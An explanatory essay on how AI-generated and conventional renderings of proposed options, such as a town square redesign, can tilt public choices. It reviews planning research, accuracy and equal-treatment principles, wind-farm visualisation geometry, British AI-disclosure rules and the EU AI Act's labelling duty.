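# How AI-generated depictions of proposed options can steer group decisions

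## What a picture adds to a choice between proposals

Groups often have to choose between things that do not exist yet, as when a council picks a street design, a jury ranks entries in an architecture competition, or residents vote on an extension to their building. They used to work from a written proposal, a plan and, if the budget allowed, an artist's impression. Today anyone with a photograph of the site can get a lifelike picture of each option within a minute or two from an image model, an AI system that produces or edits pictures from a written request. Such pictures increasingly shape how planners and designers present the future of cities, according to *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the design and governance of public space.

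A depiction is any picture, video, mockup or explorable scene that shows what a proposed option would look like. A rendering is a depiction that a computer produces, either from a measured 3D model or with a generative AI model.

Suppose a town's residents will vote on what to do with their main square, where cars now drive and park. One proposal closes the square to cars, lays stone paving and plants twelve trees. The other rebuilds it with forty parking spaces and a wider pavement along the shops. Residents can also choose to leave the square as it is. Before the vote, the planning office gives an AI a photograph of the square and the text of the two proposals, and the AI draws the result of each. Nobody asks for a picture of the unchanged square, since anyone can go and see it.

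### What the words leave open

The text of the car-free proposal specifies the paving, the number of trees and the absence of cars. It doesn't specify the weather, the season, the hour, how many people are about and what they are doing, how old the trees are, or where the viewer stands. A resident can vote for the text without deciding any of these details, but whoever draws the square has to decide them all, because a picture shows the square at a particular moment and from a particular viewpoint.

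Planners tolerate this because the alternative is often worse. Few people can picture a landscape from a map, as Lewis, Sheppard and Sutherland (2004) pointed out in *Computer-based visualization of forest management* to foresters who had been showing the public logging plans as wall maps.

Designers also tend to fill in details that favour the proposal. Downes and Lange (2015), in *What you see is not always what you get*, compared 28 planning-stage renderings of twelve building and landscape projects in Sheffield and Dublin with photographs they took from nearly the same spots after the projects were finished. Every rendering showed dry weather, most showed sunshine, and the season was usually late spring or summer. Railings, street lights, traffic signs, litter bins and security cameras were most often missing. In one view of a Dublin park, the wind turbines differed greatly in size from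 the real ones, and a visitor would have had to stand in the water to see the scene. The renderings of Chimney Park, a children's play space beside a Dublin street, showed no traffic.

Some of this happens for practical reasons, since detailed planting plans usually come after the renderings and a scene with fewer objects takes less time to make. Downes and Lange compared images and did not ask viewers how they would vote, so their small sample shows which way the images lean but not how much that affects viewers. Still, each detail could matter in the square. Showing the twelve trees at forty years old makes a much better case for closing a road than showing them as saplings in their first winter. A crowd on the paving raises hopes for a busy square that a small town may not be able to fill. A high viewpoint makes objects in the foreground look smaller, and in the parking proposal those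 objects would be cars.

Even a picture's silence is a detail of this sort. A still picture of forty parking spaces, for example, leaves out the noise of engines. Lindquist, Lange and Kang (2016), in *From 3D landscape visualization to environmental simulation*, found that adding sound significantly changed how people responded to computer-made landscapes.

### Tilt, and what people mean by "realistic"

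A tilt is a change in a group's choice caused by how the options are depicted rather than by the options themselves. Suppose one group of residents sees pictures of two proposals, one of them for a car-free square, under the same grey sky, and 45 in 100 choose the square. A similar group sees the same proposals with sunshine on the square only, and 55 in 100 choose it. Neither proposal includes the sunshine, so the ten extra votes per 100 are tilt.

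Pictures often change people's minds by teaching them something about an option. If the parking picture makes people notice that forty spaces take up half the square, and they turn against the proposal for that reason, they have learned something about it, provided that forty spaces really would take up that much room. Nobody can tell from a single vote how much of the result comes from learning and how much from the picture's tilt. Separating the two requires comparing votes on the same proposals with different depictions.

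People who defend or attack such pictures usually argue about whether they are "realistic", a word with several meanings. Lange (1999) quotes a definition from computer graphics that includes giving the eye the same stimulus as the real environment, producing the same perceptual response as a real scene, and creating the impression of a real scene. A picture can do one of these and fail at another, so separate terms are useful.

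**Photorealism** is how much a depiction looks like a photograph, whether or not it is correct. **Accuracy** is how closely it matches what would be built or would happen. A depiction has **response equivalence**, an idea that Downes and Lange trace to a 1977 paper by Appleyard, if people react to it as they would to the real thing. For example, a picture of the car-free square has it if residents who see the picture find the place about as pleasant, safe and empty as they would after standing in the finished square.

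A photorealistic picture of the square can still be inaccurate. A picture of the car-free proposal could pass for a photograph, with wet light on the stone and a waiter carrying a tray, yet show trees that are decades old, make the square a third wider than it is, and leave out the bus stop. A line drawing made from the surveyor's measurements could put every kerb in the right place and show twelve thin trees at the height at which the nursery will deliver them. The drawing would be more accurate, but its sketchiness would probably make it less persuasive.

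Lewis and colleagues describe much the same split in older forestry techniques. A wireframe, a lattice of lines computed from elevation data, rates very low on realism. A photomontage, in which someone paints the change onto a photograph of the site, looks highly realistic, and the public and decision makers believe it. But its accuracy is questionable because it depends so much on the preparer's judgement. An AI edit of a photograph is closest to the photomontage, except that the model's output replaces much of the preparer's judgement.

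*GIS-based visualisation of rural landscapes* notes that the level of realism changes how accurate and how certain viewers think an image is, and that planners rarely have data detailed enough for the realism that software can now produce. The town's council may not have chosen the stone yet, but the picture shows a particular stone as sharply as it shows the centuries-old church. Lange (2011) argues in *99 volumes later* that a more abstract picture is therefore better early in the design, but adds that the point needs more experiments.

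Response equivalence is harder to establish than accuracy because it concerns people as well as images. In a *Landscape Journal* review of research on landscape simulation, Sheppard separates the test of response equivalence, which compares people's responses to the picture with their responses to the place, from the test of accuracy, which compares the picture with the view. Heft, in *What's Wrong with Using Photographs of the Environment in Environmental Perception Research?*, doubts that even an accurate photograph can stand in for a place, since someone looking at a photograph of a square is a spectator and can't walk about and do things there.

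Accurate pictures can still favor one proposal. The town has sunny days and wet days, so a sunny picture of the car-free square and a wet picture of the parking proposal can both be correct in every detail, but showing them side by side is unfair to the parking proposal.

### Three kinds of tilt

The two pictures with different weather are an example of tilt between depicted options. This kind of tilt is the easiest to spot because both pictures hang on the same wall. It is also, in principle, the easiest to fix, because the planning office can ask for the same hour, season, viewpoint and number of people in both.

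A group's choice can also tilt when one option is depicted and another is only described. At the meeting, a resident suggests closing the square to cars at weekends only, which nobody has drawn. The other residents now have to compare a picture with a spoken suggestion, and it isn't obvious which has the advantage. The depicted option is easier to remember and to want, but the spoken one lets each listener imagine the version he or she likes best, without details such as ugly bollards to object to.

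The remaining kind is a tilt for or against the present state. Residents have seen the square in bad weather, with the bins out and a van across the pavement, but they see each proposal only on one good afternoon. Downes and Lange found that renderings leave out objects that people walk past every day in the existing street, so a tidy picture of any proposal makes the present look shabby by comparison. Lange notes that people can check a picture of existing conditions against the place, but they have nothing to check a picture of the future against.

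A picture can also turn people against the proposal it shows. *WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in Montréal in which five groups of residents, designers and AI specialists used an image model to discuss public spaces. Generating pictures during the discussion helped people exchange ideas, but participants found many of the pictures polished and out of context. They also reported trouble getting the model to show local architecture and the needs of people with reduced mobility. The workshop did not measure votes, but a resident who sees an attractive but generic redesign of the town's square could well decide to keep the old one.

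Removing one bias from the pictures can leave another in place. If the AI draws both proposals at noon in June with the same number of happy families, the pictures don't favor either proposal over the other, but both proposals look better than they would in February.

### From Repton's flaps to image models

The English landscape gardener Humphry Repton (1752–1818) was, according to Downes and Lange, the first practitioner to make before-and-after views systematically. He presented his schemes to landowners in albums with watercolours, many in red leather, which people came to call Red Books. The Morgan Library's *Humphry Repton's Red Books* shows two of them with their hinged and sliding overlays. The Garden History Blog's *Repton in a flap! Red Books and theatricality…* (2018) explains that Repton painted the estate as it would look after his improvements, painted its present state on a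 second sheet, cut that sheet to cover only the parts due to change, and glued it on as a flap. The client lifted the flap to see the improvements. Beresford (2019), in *The art of concealment and the concealment of art*, writes that the flaps made apparently minor changes look dramatic and gave nervous owners the confidence to go ahead. Repton's friend William Marshall called the result "rural pantomime". Carter and McEwen, in *Country Life*, note that Repton showed his schemes fully grown, often against an unsatisfactory present. This matters more for a vote, because it biases the comparison against the present state. The next step in Lange's history of the field came in 1977, when foresters published computer drawings of logged hillsides with abstract symbols for trees. In the early 1980s researchers in Berkeley, Syracuse and Lund moved miniature cameras through physical models. Digital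 photomontage reached the planning journals in 1990, and virtual and augmented reality followed. All of these took training, money or both. Image models removed most of the labour, including the need for a person to decide how old each tree should look.

### What an image model does with a request and a photograph

Many image models are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise so that the program can remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, while the written request steers the process. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, studied a model that does this in 28 steps. They distinguish what the request specifies from what emerges during the process, and layout, lighting and viewpoint apparently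 settle earlier than colour and texture. In one of their examples, the request was for a capital letter A, and the letter came out dark green although the request didn't include a colour.

The same thing happens with whole objects. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) warns that a request for a street with cars may also produce pedestrians or bicycles, and that a request for a child may produce one who is smiling outdoors in neat clothes. The paper offers these as illustrations and gives no counts. In a demonstration in its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, OpenAI gave its model the same one-sentence request three times, for a football team celebrating in a stadium, and changed only how much the model planned before drawing. One trophy had a crown on it and another a laurel wreath, and a large sign stood in front of the players in two of the pictures and in the stands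 in the other.

Users can easily change the details they specify. In the same guide, one added sentence asks for a sunset scene to become a winter evening with snowfall. But OpenAI tells users to treat camera terms as cues for the look of a picture, with no guarantee of physical exactness. A request for the square "at eye level, 50 mm lens" will therefore produce an image that looks like such a photograph but may show the wrong distance from the church to the shops.

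Because the town has a photograph to start from, the planning office can use inpainting. The office marks the roadway, and the model replaces the marked part and keeps the rest. To change a background, recent systems typically read the instruction, separate the background from the objects in front of it, and generate new content for the gap, according to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026).

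The model aims to keep the rest of the image unchanged, but it may not succeed. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, which covers the preceding version of the model, the marked area is only a guide, and the model may not follow its exact shape. The guide also warns that the model can have difficulty placing elements precisely, and that a language model may rewrite the user's request before the drawing starts. *SR-Edit* (2026), a paper on a new editing method, traces unwanted changes to the noise at the start of the process, which can make the whole image drift. So if the planning office asks only for new paving, the picture may also show cleaner shopfronts and omit the bus stop. For any area that must stay identical, OpenAI advises pasting the approved edit back into the original photograph. That would preserve the bus stop, but the height of the twelve trees would still come from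 the model unless someone had specified and checked it.

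## The case that realistic depictions help groups decide

People who favour realistic depictions can accept that an AI picture of the car-free square may get the age of the trees wrong and still want residents to see it. Without it, residents would vote based on a paragraph and a plan, and most people can't picture a place from those.

### Who loses out when there are only words and maps

Lewis and colleagues made this argument about logging plans in British Columbia, which the public had to judge from wall maps and written reports. In 2000 the province's Forest Practices Board concluded that people usually had enough opportunity to comment but often lacked the technical knowledge to make informed comments on material in that form. Lewis and colleagues add that people who work with maps every day take the skill of reading them for granted.

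This gives experts an advantage in a meeting. In the town's case, the traffic engineer can see from the plan of the parking proposal that cars will have to reverse across the path to the school. A shopkeeper may care more about that path, but has to take the engineer's word for it. Lewis and colleagues want pictures partly as a check on the people who supply the information. With a picture, locals can notice a problem they would have missed on a map, and after the logging they can compare the picture with the hillside.

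Pictures can also show how a proposal would play out over time. One series in the same primer shows a lakeside forest before harvesting and then in years 1, 40 and 80 of the logging plan. An accurate statement that the forest will eventually regrow would not show a sixty-year-old neighbour what it will look like in the early years, which are the ones they will mostly live with.

Describing a proposal only in words can also favour the status quo. Residents know the existing square from years of crossing it, but they have only read about the car-free one. For anyone who can't picture the new square, keeping the old one is the safer vote. Suppose most residents would choose the car-free square if they could walk around a finished one, and reject it only because they can't imagine it. The planning office has then tilted the vote by withholding pictures, just as it could have by showing flattering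 ones. On this view, a text-only ballot isn't neutral, because text is also a way of presenting the options.

Bierkle and Reisenbichler (2025) start from the same idea in their thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, *Zukunftsbilder in der Raumplanung* ("images of the future in spatial planning"). They write that necessary redesigns of cities often fail because the public can't imagine them. Researchers have also tested this claim with pictures of car-free streets. In one of the thesis's case studies, Sophie Braun, an architect who owns property in Vienna's Kettenbrückengasse, wanted to make the street greener and asked them for pictures to show to local politicians. Bierkle and Reisenbichler used AI to make one picture with wider pavements and rows of trees, and another with the whole street given over mainly to pedestrians.

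Braun told them that even she could not have imagined the change without the picture. Others on the street joined her, and the picture led the group to expand its aim from a tree here and there to a zone that pedestrians and cars would share. The district politicians replied that they had no budget and that replanting would have to wait until the pipes needed work. They suggested temporary seating areas instead.

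One organiser's account is weak evidence, especially when the interviewers made the pictures. The argument also assumes that people who imagine a change poorly will oppose it, but some must support it for the same reason. Someone who reads "stone paving and twelve trees" may picture a piazza in Tuscany and vote for something the town can't build. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare votes based on text alone with votes based on pictures, and ideally with opinions of the finished place. Lewis and colleagues didn't test this, and acknowledged that very little was known about how visualisations affect people's responses to real decisions.

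### Who can afford a picture

Until recently, usually only the side that wanted to build something could pay for pictures of it. In 2004, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the best landscape models were slow to make and required a lot of training, but predicted that within five to ten years most community organisations, including First Nations bands, would have access to such tools. Professionals still ran the software when Kwartler and Longo (2008), drawing on their work as planning consultants, argued in *Visioning and Visualization* that visual simulation had become one of the most powerful ways to engage citizens and lay decision makers.

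With an image model, residents can make pictures of their proposals themselves. Bierkle and Reisenbichler cite a 2025 study by Preussner and colleagues in which a participant was glad to no longer depend on professionals and their tools to express what people want. In the town, the resident who suggested closing the square only at weekends could bring a picture of that option to the next meeting.

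This helps only if the cheap picture works about as well as the expensive one. Reisenbichler, who wrote this part of the thesis, tested that with a photograph of a street in Berlin and a conventional rendering of the street without cars. He used Adobe Firefly, an image model, to make another car-free version from the same photograph, and matched the rendering's viewpoint, people, seats and plants as closely as he could. In January 2025 he and his co-author showed A3 prints to 100 passers-by at two places in Vienna, swapping the prints between the places on the second day. Each person saw one picture, was not told how it was made, and rated its attractiveness from −2 to +2. The AI picture averaged 0.34 and the conventional one 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

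With 50 people per picture, the test could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. It also measured only attractiveness, and an attractive picture doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the proposal. Still, passers-by showed no sign of preferring the professionally made picture, so a group without money may no longer look less professional than the other side.

The thesis describes a workshop where planners expected opponents of a scheme to respond with their own pictures, and where they feared populism in planning. A supporter of realistic depictions could welcome the opponents' pictures, because a dispute is fairer when both sides can produce them, not just the developer.

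### What people take from a picture

In October 2023 the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* published seven before-and-after images that Bierkle and Reisenbichler had made with AI. They showed Viennese streets and squares with plants in place of parked cars. Readers left 792 comments. Of the 375 that Reisenbichler could sort by topic, 35% were about moving traffic, 22% about parking and 14% about the images or AI. The readers of one newspaper don't represent Vienna, but these readers mostly argued about the proposal, which would have been less likely if the pictures had mainly dazzled them.

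Reisenbichler also analysed a survey of 432 Viennese, chosen to match the city's population by age, sex and education. They rated ten such pairs of images from −2 (no support at all) to +2 (full support). A greener, accessible bank for the river Wien averaged 1.30, while a car-free residential street, Gaulachergasse, averaged −0.07. Across all ten, people in households without a car averaged 0.80, and those in households with one averaged 0.24. Support therefore varied with what respondents stood to lose (the river scheme, for example, removed no parking), even though the same two people had made all the images with AI. This suggests that respondents were judging the proposals as well as the artwork. But some images may have been prettier than others, and nobody rated the schemes from a description alone, so the survey can't show what difference the images made.

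Lobriza-Kalt, Gürçınar and colleagues, in *Towards evaluating the effects of visualization and task types on urban planning* (2026), compared choices made from different views. Their 40 participants were mostly students with little or no planning experience, and the city was fictional, so nobody had memories of it or a stake in it. Participants chose between two park designs, which they saw both in a flat view from directly above and in an oblique 3D view, like a drone photograph. With the flat view they split evenly, and 5% couldn't decide. With the oblique view 75% chose the second design, and nobody was undecided.

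Their comments help explain the shift. With the flat view, people talked about distances, such as how close the kiosk was to the football pitch, while with the oblique view they mentioned the shade from the trees and the space a kiosk in the middle would waste. Both views had the same number of trees, but the researchers had switched off the shadows in the flat one. Shade is a real benefit of trees, so supporters of realistic depictions can fairly say people learned something from the oblique view. But the amount of shade in the picture depends on the time of day someone chose to show.

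The experiment can't show that the 75% chose the better park, because there was no right answer. Some people may also have changed their minds just because the researchers asked them twice, and the paper reports no comparison group that answered twice from the same view.

In another task, participants chose one of four sites for a tower, first from a map combined with street-level 3D views and then from an oblique view. In one neighbourhood only 10% changed their choice, apparently because both presentations clearly showed that one site was already among tall buildings. In a second neighbourhood, where the best site was less obvious, 42.5% changed. Pictures may therefore matter most, for better or worse, when a decision is close, as in a town evenly divided over its square.

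Comparing a picture with the finished place is a firmer test of the picture. In *The role of computer visualization in the communication of urban design*, Wergles and Muhar (2009) made this comparison for a large square in Vienna. Half of their 76 participants visited the remodelled square, the other half saw visualisations of the proposal, and the researchers compared the two groups' written answers to open questions. The visualisations conveyed texture, movement and some sensory qualities of the design poorly, so responses to them did not fully match responses to the square itself. But the visualisations conveyed some other aspects of the design better than a visit did, because they drew attention to whatever was in the centre or foreground.

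A realistic picture can draw attention to one feature of a design, which can help a group that needs to discuss that feature. It also lets whoever composes the picture influence what the group discusses. In the parking proposal, residents would probably talk about different things depending on whether the foreground showed a row of parked cars or the wider pavement along the shops.

### Liking a picture and judging well from it

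The main objection is that people may like photorealistic views but judge less accurately from them. Herman, Plačková and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Appearances can be deceiving* with 100 people and 3D models of a district of Brno in the Czech Republic, shown as it was and as it might become, each in two styles. In the symbolised style, colours and a legend showed what each building or area was for. The photorealistic style had textured surfaces, vegetation, vehicles and benches. With each style, respondents named the main use of four marked areas and picked the place where land use would change most. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 62 respondents with cartographic knowledge ("experts") and the 38 without it.

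| Task | Experts, symbolised | Experts, photorealistic | Laypeople, symbolised | Laypeople, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the land use | 95.6 | 91.5 | 82.2 | 80.3 |
| Finding the largest change | 64.5 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| All tasks | 89.4 | 85.2 | 78.4 | 77.9 |

Over the whole sample, people got 85.2% of answers right with the symbolised models and 82.4% with the photorealistic ones, though 69% liked the photorealistic models more. The objection is right that people can prefer one kind of model and still be less accurate with it, but the gap in accuracy is small, and Herman and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance. The gap nearly disappears among laypeople, whom such pictures are mainly meant to help.

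Even this gap is hard to interpret because of the study's design. The symbolised models had an advantage because a colour-coded legend comes close to giving away the land use. But everyone answered the questions about the symbolised models first, so practice may have helped them with the photorealistic ones. Since 75% of respondents called the symbolised models more informative, many must have liked the photorealistic style while recognising that they could learn more from the symbolised one.

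Realistic views gave much worse results for distance. Lobriza-Kalt and colleagues asked their participants to estimate the walking distance between two marked points, with a scale bar in every view. With the flat view, 80% of the estimates were within about 11 metres of the true distance, compared with 30% for the oblique view and 20% for the street-level view. Half of the street-level estimates were more than 50 metres off. An AI-edited photograph of the square is also a street-level view, but it usually has no scale bar and the model may have changed the distances, so it is a poor basis for judging whether the market stalls will fit.

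Supporters can reply that a group can see both kinds of view. Kwartler and Longo describe a public hearing in Manhattan where planners used a plain model of the buildings' bulk alongside a photorealistic one. Herman and colleagues also consider the two styles complementary. In the town, a measured plan could show how much room the forty parking spaces take up, and a picture could suggest what it would be like to sit next to them.

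Lobriza-Kalt and colleagues warn, however, that redundant formats can overload people and distract them from the decision. Before the tasks, 40% of their participants preferred the map combined with street-level views for planning decisions, but afterwards only 12.5% did, and the rest preferred the oblique view. This doesn't refute the reply, because buildings hid some of the alternatives in the street-level views, and the study did not test a plan beside an oblique view. For estimating distances, preference for the flat view rose by ten percentage points after the task, although nobody had told participants how well they had done. People who have both kinds of view may be fairly good at picking the right one for the question.

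### Early ideas and detailed plans

Bierkle and Reisenbichler conclude that AI pictures are most useful early on, while a group is still working out what it wants. At the workshop Bierkle analysed, 14 people from research, planning practice and government discussed where the pictures would fit into planning. They thought pictures could help a discussion, as they had at the Montréal workshop, because everyone would be talking about the same thing and could say what they liked and what was missing. They thought such pictures would be unsuitable from the preliminary design onwards, because the work then requires too much specialist planning. Only a few of them had used image models for more than experiments, but people who had worked with Bierkle and Reisenbichler's pictures also saw the main benefit in early phases.

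A political adviser in Vienna explained in an interview why the pictures are less useful later. He considered visualisations the only way to convey a plan to most people, since few can judge distances well. But he found the AI pictures too imprecise for political communication and not enough like Vienna. He said a usable picture would show trees only where underground pipes leave room for them.

The newspaper images had a similar problem. They showed few trees because Firefly often drew trees growing into the façades, and they showed cobblestones because it drew other surfaces less reliably. Some readers then complained that there was too little greenery and that cobbles are bad for wheelchairs. They were objecting to the limits of the software, and in a vote on a finished proposal, such objections could count against paving that nobody had planned.

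Some workshop participants warned that a picture can crowd out residents' ideas if they see it before they have discussed their aims, and that a realistic one can provoke resistance because people feel that someone has already decided for them. They advised starting with open discussion and then using pictures to illustrate the aims that come out of it. Residents of the town could use quick AI edits this way while they work out what to propose, but for the vote they would need pictures based on the surveyor's measurements and the planting plan.

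## The case for rules of accuracy and equal treatment

The surveyor's measurements and the planting plan determine where the kerbs go and how tall the trees are on delivery, but the planning office could still choose the weather and viewpoint to suit the proposal it prefers. Some people therefore think that depictions should inform a public choice only if they follow rules, and that the rules should come before the pictures. Once residents have seen a sunny car-free square next to a wet car park, both sides know which weather helps them, and anyone who then proposes a rule about weather looks partisan.

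Sheppard (2001), in *Guidance for crystal ball gazers*, argued that people who make landscape visualisations need a code of ethics because planners and the public rely on their pictures of the future. Downes and Lange cite two of his reasons. The first is that authorities regulated the text of environmental impact statements but generally set no standards for the pictures. The second is that he expected that, as pictures became common in public decisions, people would dispute their truthfulness and go to court when the finished project looked different.

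### Sheppard's aims and code

In 1989, Sheppard set out three aims for a visualisation: to convey understanding of the project, demonstrate its own credibility, and avoid bias in people's responses to it. A picture of the car-free square meets the first aim if a resident can tell from it where the bus will stop. It meets the second if a sceptical shopkeeper can find out how the office made it and which parts are guesses. The third is the hardest to confirm because it is close to response equivalence.

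His 2001 code includes six principles: accuracy, representativeness, visual clarity, interest, legitimacy and access to visual information. In the town, accuracy would cover the position of the kerbs, the height of the trees and the bus stop. Representativeness would rule out showing only a June afternoon from a balcony. Residents would need views from places where they walk, in ordinary weather, and depicting more than one year, since the twelve trees will look thin at first.

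Visual clarity concerns whether people can take in a picture, and interest concerns whether they bother to look at it. A picture that half hides the forty parking spaces behind a tree would fail on clarity. A wireframe might be perfectly accurate and still not interest most people at the meeting. But the office could also use the principle of interest to justify adding the waiter and the happy families, so the principle can work against accuracy.

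For legitimacy, the office could keep the original photograph, the survey data, the request it gave the AI and a list of later changes. Access would mean that every voter, including those who can't come to the meeting, can see the same pictures in good time. Sheppard called the code interim and invited others to test and amend it. He also wanted it to cover how people present the images and how they interpret viewers' reactions.

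A vote between several proposals also needs **equal treatment**, which means depicting every option with the same care, viewpoint, conditions and level of finish. A picture can meet all six principles and still give its option an unfair advantage over another. The planning office could make both pictures from one photograph and hang that photograph next to them, so that residents can compare the proposals with the unchanged square as it looked on the same afternoon. If the weekend closure is also on the ballot, the office would have to depict it too.

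Pictures made under the same conditions can't always have the same content, though. Closing the square to cars may change how many people sit in it, so a rule that put twenty people in every picture could hide a benefit of the car-free proposal. But if the office guesses how many people each proposal would attract, its guesses may be wishful. A workable rule would hold constant whatever the proposals don't affect, such as the weather, season and hour, and let the rest vary only where the office has evidence, for example pedestrian counts from a similar square. A single viewpoint can also favour one option. If a view from the shops puts the wider pavement in the foreground and a view from the church puts the parked cars there, the office should show both views of every option.

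### Checking renderings against finished places

Downes and Lange's comparison of 28 renderings with twelve finished projects suggests that designers often fall short of these principles when nobody enforces them. The projects included a suburban park, a play space, university buildings and a waterside plaza. None had a major design change after the renderings were made, so redesign can't explain most of the differences between the renderings and the finished projects.

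Downes and Lange photographed the sites during one week of August 2010, holding the camera about 1.6 metres above the ground. They laid a transparent copy of each photograph over the rendering to find the closest match, using cues such as a roofline or the edge of a footpath. Then they traced the outlines of buildings, plants, lights and street furniture in both images, and noted perspective, materials, people, traffic and weather.

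They found several departures from reality besides the constant dry weather and the missing signs and bins. The rendering of Jessop West, a University of Sheffield building beside a tram line, left out the overhead power lines and the railings along the street. In the rendering of Tudor Square, also in Sheffield, the surrounding buildings had been inserted one at a time, at angles that didn't match the site. Designers often omitted existing trees, apparently to improve the view of a new building, but usually showed new trees in full leaf. Many renderings used a raised viewpoint, which fits in more detail but can distort the sense of scale.

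Some errors made a project look worse. The rendering of Father Collins Park in Dublin showed semi-mature trees but almost no reeds along the water. In the finished park, the reeds soften the hard concrete edge of the promenade. A rule of accuracy would have required correcting both the trees and the reeds, whereas a reviewer checking only for flattering errors could have missed the reeds.

Downes and Lange suggest guidelines could set the viewpoint at average eye level, address missing street furniture, and have designers tell viewers about a picture's limitations. They also suggest that it may be better to show a material only once the designers have agreed on it. In the town's pictures, the paving would then stay plain grey until the council had chosen the stone.

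This small, qualitative study didn't measure viewers' reactions. It also can't show how common each departure is elsewhere, since it covered only renderings that were easy to find. All the photographs date from August, so they don't show the places in winter. Even the oversized trees are hard to judge, because Downes and Lange didn't know which year the rendering of Father Collins Park depicted. The council finished the park in 2009, and trees that were too big for 2010 might have been about right for 2020. A caption with the year would have let them judge the trees' size.

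### Why wind-farm pictures need a fixed lens and viewing distance

Wind farms have had more detailed guidance than most projects, partly because a small change in technique can make a turbine look much smaller. Downes and Lange note that in 2010 the press reported allegations that images commissioned by the developers of several Scottish wind farms misrepresented the turbines. They also cite 2007 research that found wide-angle panoramas can make turbines look smaller than they are.

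The reason is geometrical. A print shows a turbine at its true apparent size if

*h / v = H / D*

where *h* is the turbine's height on the paper, *v* is the distance from the eye to the paper, *H* is the turbine's real height and *D* is its distance from the place where the photographer stood. Take a turbine 150 metres tall and 3 kilometres away, so that *H / D* is 1/20. Someone who holds the print 50 centimetres from the eye should see a turbine 25 millimetres tall. A camera with a 50 mm lens and a sensor 36 mm wide produces exactly that when the print is 36 centimetres wide.

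Now suppose the developer prints a 90-degree panorama on the same sheet of paper. The turbine shrinks to about 11 millimetres, and from 50 centimetres it looks more than 6 kilometres away, even though nobody has altered it and every hill is in the right place. A viewer could correct the effect by holding the paper about 23 centimetres from the eye, but few people would think to do that.

A rule about the lens alone therefore isn't enough. Downes and Lange report that specialists in wind-farm images advised a lens of 70 to 80 mm as the closest match to the human eye, while photographers traditionally say the same of a 50 mm lens. By the formula, a print from either lens can be accurate if the viewer holds it at the right distance. On the same paper, a 70 mm lens would make the turbine 35 millimetres tall, which is correct from 70 centimetres and too large from 50. A standard has to fix the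 lens, the print size and the viewing distance together. It also has to fix the viewpoint, because a developer could otherwise take the photograph from behind a hedge that hides the turbines. Downes and Lange warn that misleading guidelines can do as much harm as having none, citing the wind-farm disputes as an example.

The town could apply the same test to its square. The office would record the photographer's position and the lens used, then check that the AI edit hasn't changed the size of the church door.

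The British handbook *Guidelines for landscape and visual impact assessment* (2013), from the Landscape Institute and the Institute of Environmental Management and Assessment, allows two standards. Photomontages for planning applications and public inquiries must be technically accurate to a degree that suits the project. Images that simply show the nature of a development may be less accurate but must still represent it fairly. The handbook stresses that everyone must understand which kind they are looking at, because the two can look alike. Image models make this harder because a picture generated in a minute can look as careful as one that took a surveyor several days.

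*Windenergie und Landschaftsbild* (2025), a briefing from the German wind and solar agency Fachagentur Wind und Solar, likewise says that good visualisations must meet quality criteria. It advises caution with images from parties to a dispute, which can differ substantially from neutral ones. Supporters of rules would therefore be less happy than supporters of realistic depictions for each side to bring its own pictures to the meeting. They would want both sides to work from the same photograph and survey.

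### Declarations in British planning

British authorities have started to regulate AI images, mainly by asking people to declare them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England and examines major infrastructure projects, published guidance in September 2024. In *When AI meets planning*, Pinnock and Polycarpou of the law firm Dentons write that the guidance asked people to disclose AI images of property, objects or places and to identify changes such as an added or removed building. They complain that it defined AI broadly enough to include a spellchecker. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) reports that the Inspectorate updated the guidance in February 2026. The current text, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, exempts routine tools such as spellcheckers.

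Some councils, including Highland Council in northern Scotland (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*) and Mid Devon District Council in south-west England (*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions*), want a similar statement with a planning application. PEDW, which handles appeals in Wales, has published *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026). For appeals in Scotland, the Scottish Government has a policy statement on AI, *Planning and Environmental Appeals*.

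| Authority | What people must say about an altered image | If they don't, or if they misuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highland Council | Which AI tool they used and how, which parts changed, what they checked | May affect how the council assesses the submission |
| Mid Devon District Council | Whether AI changed, enhanced, added or removed content, and which elements | No specific penalty |
| Planning Inspectorate | How they used AI, which parts it produced, what they checked | Improper use may lead to an order to pay costs |
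| PEDW | Any alteration, with AI or another tool, which must also help the inspector understand the evidence | PEDW disregards the image and may award costs |
| Scottish Government | That they used AI, and which tool; officials may ask for the original | May affect the weight of the submission |

Mid Devon District Council has the most explicit accuracy requirement. On its *Declaration of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use* form, applicants who used AI confirm that the evidence accurately reflects the proposal. In the web version of the requirement, the council also asks whether anyone has independently reviewed or verified the AI content.

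The Planning Inspectorate cautions against exaggerated illustrations, but one of its sample declarations shows how vague a promise of accuracy can be. The planning agent in the sample describes an AI image of an extension as both "for illustrative purposes only" and "an accurate illustrative representation". A neighbour who wants to know whether the extension will block light to the kitchen can't tell from this whether the image shows the roof at the right height.

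Of the five rules, only PEDW's applies to every editing tool. The other four require people to declare an image only if they used AI to make or change it. A designer who puts forty-year-old trees in a conventional rendering has nothing to declare, while a resident who uses AI to draw the trees at their delivered height must explain how they used it. The authorities expect accurate evidence from everyone, but a declaration about AI won't help them discover that the designer's rendering is inaccurate.

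Declarations also depend on people being honest and understanding the question. During the examination of H2 Teesside, a proposed hydrogen plant, the inspector asked all parties whether they had used AI. Pinnock and Polycarpou report that the interested parties all said they had not, and that a highways planning manager wasn't sure what the inspector was asking.

None of these rules would necessarily cover the town's vote. The authorities wrote them for planning casework, where there is usually one scheme to approve or refuse. The rules don't require anyone to show rival options from the same viewpoint or in the same weather.

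### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies far beyond planning, requires providers (the organisations that put AI systems on the market) to mark AI-generated or manipulated images in a way that software can detect. Deployers (those who use the systems professionally, including public authorities) must visibly disclose that a "deep fake" is artificial. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because residents looking at a poster in the town hall wouldn't see it.

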